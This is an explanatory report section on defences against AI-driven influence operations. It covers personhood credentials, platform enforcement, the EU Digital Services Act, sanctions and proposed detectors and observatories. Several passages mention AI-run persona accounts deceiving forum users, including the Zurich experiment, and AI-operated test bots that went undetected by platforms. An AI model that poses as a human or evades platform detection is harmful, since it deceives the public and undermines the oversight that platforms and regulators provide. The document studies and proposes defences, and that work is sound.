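Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but not a complete solution. They point out that dissidents and whistleblowers rely on anonymity, millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts.

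The design above partly addresses the worry about anonymity, since the issuer cannot see where people use their credentials. It does not stop a government from refusing credentials to its critics or learning who has applied for one. Having several issuers would reduce these risks and exclude fewer people, because someone without a passport might qualify another way. But it would also weaken the limit on accounts, because if five issuers each give a person one credential and a forum accepts all five, that person can open five accounts.

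Renting of credentials is harder to prevent. Operators in Moldova paid people a monthly wage to post, and some people would presumably lend a credential for much less. If the going rate were $10 a month, the 500 personas in the earlier cost example would cost $5,000 a month, compared with a one-time $500 for ordinary accounts. That would deter a small operator but not a state. Lenders would run some risk, because a forum that banned the persona would also ban them.

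Schroeder and colleagues suggest charging small subscription fees and checking periodically for hijacked accounts. A fee of $1 a month would cost a member $12 a year and the operator of a thousand personas $12,000. Even $12 could exclude people in poor countries, though. No large platform has tested the whole arrangement, so its effect on influence operations is unknown.

### Platforms' own rules

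Platforms can act on conduct that only they can see in full. Their rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour apply to every user and are well suited to synthetic personas, because a platform that can show that the same operator controls fifty accounts does not need to know whether a model was involved.

Platforms act against many fake accounts but miss others. According to the California committee, Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts it judged to be bots in the last quarter of 2024, and still estimated that about 3% of its accounts were fake. The committee also cites a 2024 study in which Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues created accounts run by AI models, which platforms neither detected nor removed. Those accounts were test bots, so the study does not show how long an active campaign would last.

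Opinions differ on whether platforms want to enforce their rules. The committee thinks it is reasonable to expect that they do, because advertisers pay to reach real people. Schroeder and colleagues think platforms have the opposite incentive, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue and users cannot tell which platforms are worst. Both could be right, depending on how much advertisers know. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose, among other measures, that platforms publish audited figures on bot traffic.

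The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including risks from inauthentic use, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act lists prominent marking of deceptive content as one such step, but that item, as quoted in the Commission's guidelines, covers images, audio and video but not text. Platforms could still choose to act against synthetic personas under their general duty to reduce risks. Small forums, where an imitated voice might matter most, fall below the threshold and usually depend on unpaid moderators.

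In May 2025, after the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check whether some users were human, without learning their names. These checks have a similar aim to personhood credentials and the same weakness, because real people ran the experiment's accounts and could have passed such a check.

Outsiders have lost much of the data they need to judge whether these rules work. X ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024, and Pote and colleagues can no longer see which apps accounts use to post. The Digital Services Act has begun to restore access in Europe. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data to study risks the Act covers. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers'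 access to public data.

The main objection is privacy, since posting records can reveal a person's politics or health. Schroeder and colleagues want researchers to work with narrowly defined data in controlled environments. They would also require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to give its owner a way to contest the finding. Sensitive detection methods often flag genuine groups, so the right to contest a finding is as necessary as the disclosure.

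### Sanctions, prosecutions and the closure of American units

Governments can punish operators if they can identify and reach them. In 2018 American prosecutors indicted 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's work, but the defendants were in Russia, out of reach. One of Yevgeny Prigozhin's companies sent lawyers to contest the case, and prosecutors dropped the charges against it in 2020. Seizing an operation's infrastructure is quicker. In July 2024 the Justice Department seized two web domains behind the network of 968 X accounts, and two months later it seized 32 domains that Doppelgänger had used.

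Sanctions freeze the assets of the people and companies named and forbid business with them. In December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it accused of running generative AI tools on its own server. Investigators connect the organisation with the CopyCop network, which still set up new websites in 2025, though nobody can say how large it would have become without the sanctions. Sanctions probably hurt commercial firms more, since a company like BBS in Istanbul needs banks and foreign clients.

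The United States has dismantled much of its capacity to investigate influence operations. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center and said its remaining functions would move elsewhere in her office.

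Trump administration officials defended the closures by saying that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. Critics replied that the units had mainly tracked foreign states and warned the targets. The federal government still does some monitoring, since American officials described the Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns to the New York Times in September 2026, though they spoke anonymously. Public evidence now comes largely from AI developers, who choose which cases to publish and cannot search premises or compel witnesses.

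### Raising the cost of a fake crowd

Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any defence to stop every swarm. They aim to make swarms more complicated to run and more expensive to lose. Several of their proposals would apply no matter how well the accounts imitated a community.

One proposal would start with publicly audited detectors that watch live traffic for improbable coordination. It calls for a law requiring them, on the grounds that voluntary promises have not been enough. Because a government could use such a law to punish platforms it dislikes, the proposal suggests commercial penalties, such as excluding platforms that do not comply from advertising markets or app stores.

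Because attackers adapt, defenders would practice against simulated swarms on artificial social networks. But the channels in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram were far more alike than real ones, so a detector tuned on such a simulation might fail on the real platform.

Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts with a high probability of coming from a swarm. The user's own device would calculate that probability to protect privacy. If shields also pooled users' reports, a swarm could approve its own posts and report its opponents. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and are even more wary of a proposal for openly labelled AI agents that would answer propaganda with accurate information. They warn that a government could use such agents to suppress dissent, so they would allow the agents only under independent oversight and only where someone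 has verified the manipulation.

One proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. It would set common standards for evidence, collect limited data in ways that protect privacy, and combine this data with the work of journalists and whistleblowers. An impartial body could investigate the worst cross-border cases and publish verified reports. The observatory would not impose penalties itself, but national regulators could use its findings to support fines or sanctions.

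An observatory would fill a gap, since developers and platforms now connect prompts with accounts mainly through informal tips. It could also compare operations that used hosted models with those that did not, which no single developer can do. But it would depend on companies sharing data they now guard, and a government that appeared in one of its reports would have a motive to attack its impartiality.

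Under the remaining proposals, platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms have spread, and would give synthetic likes and views less weight when ranking posts and sharing revenue. This could affect firms that sell fake popularity more than any label would, because the likes and views their clients buy would have less effect. It would matter less to a state that wants to sow distrust and doesn't expect to make money.

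Schroeder and colleagues want these rules to cover political parties, campaigns and officeholders as well as foreign powers. They consider this politically difficult because domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading material and would have to vote to limit methods that help them.
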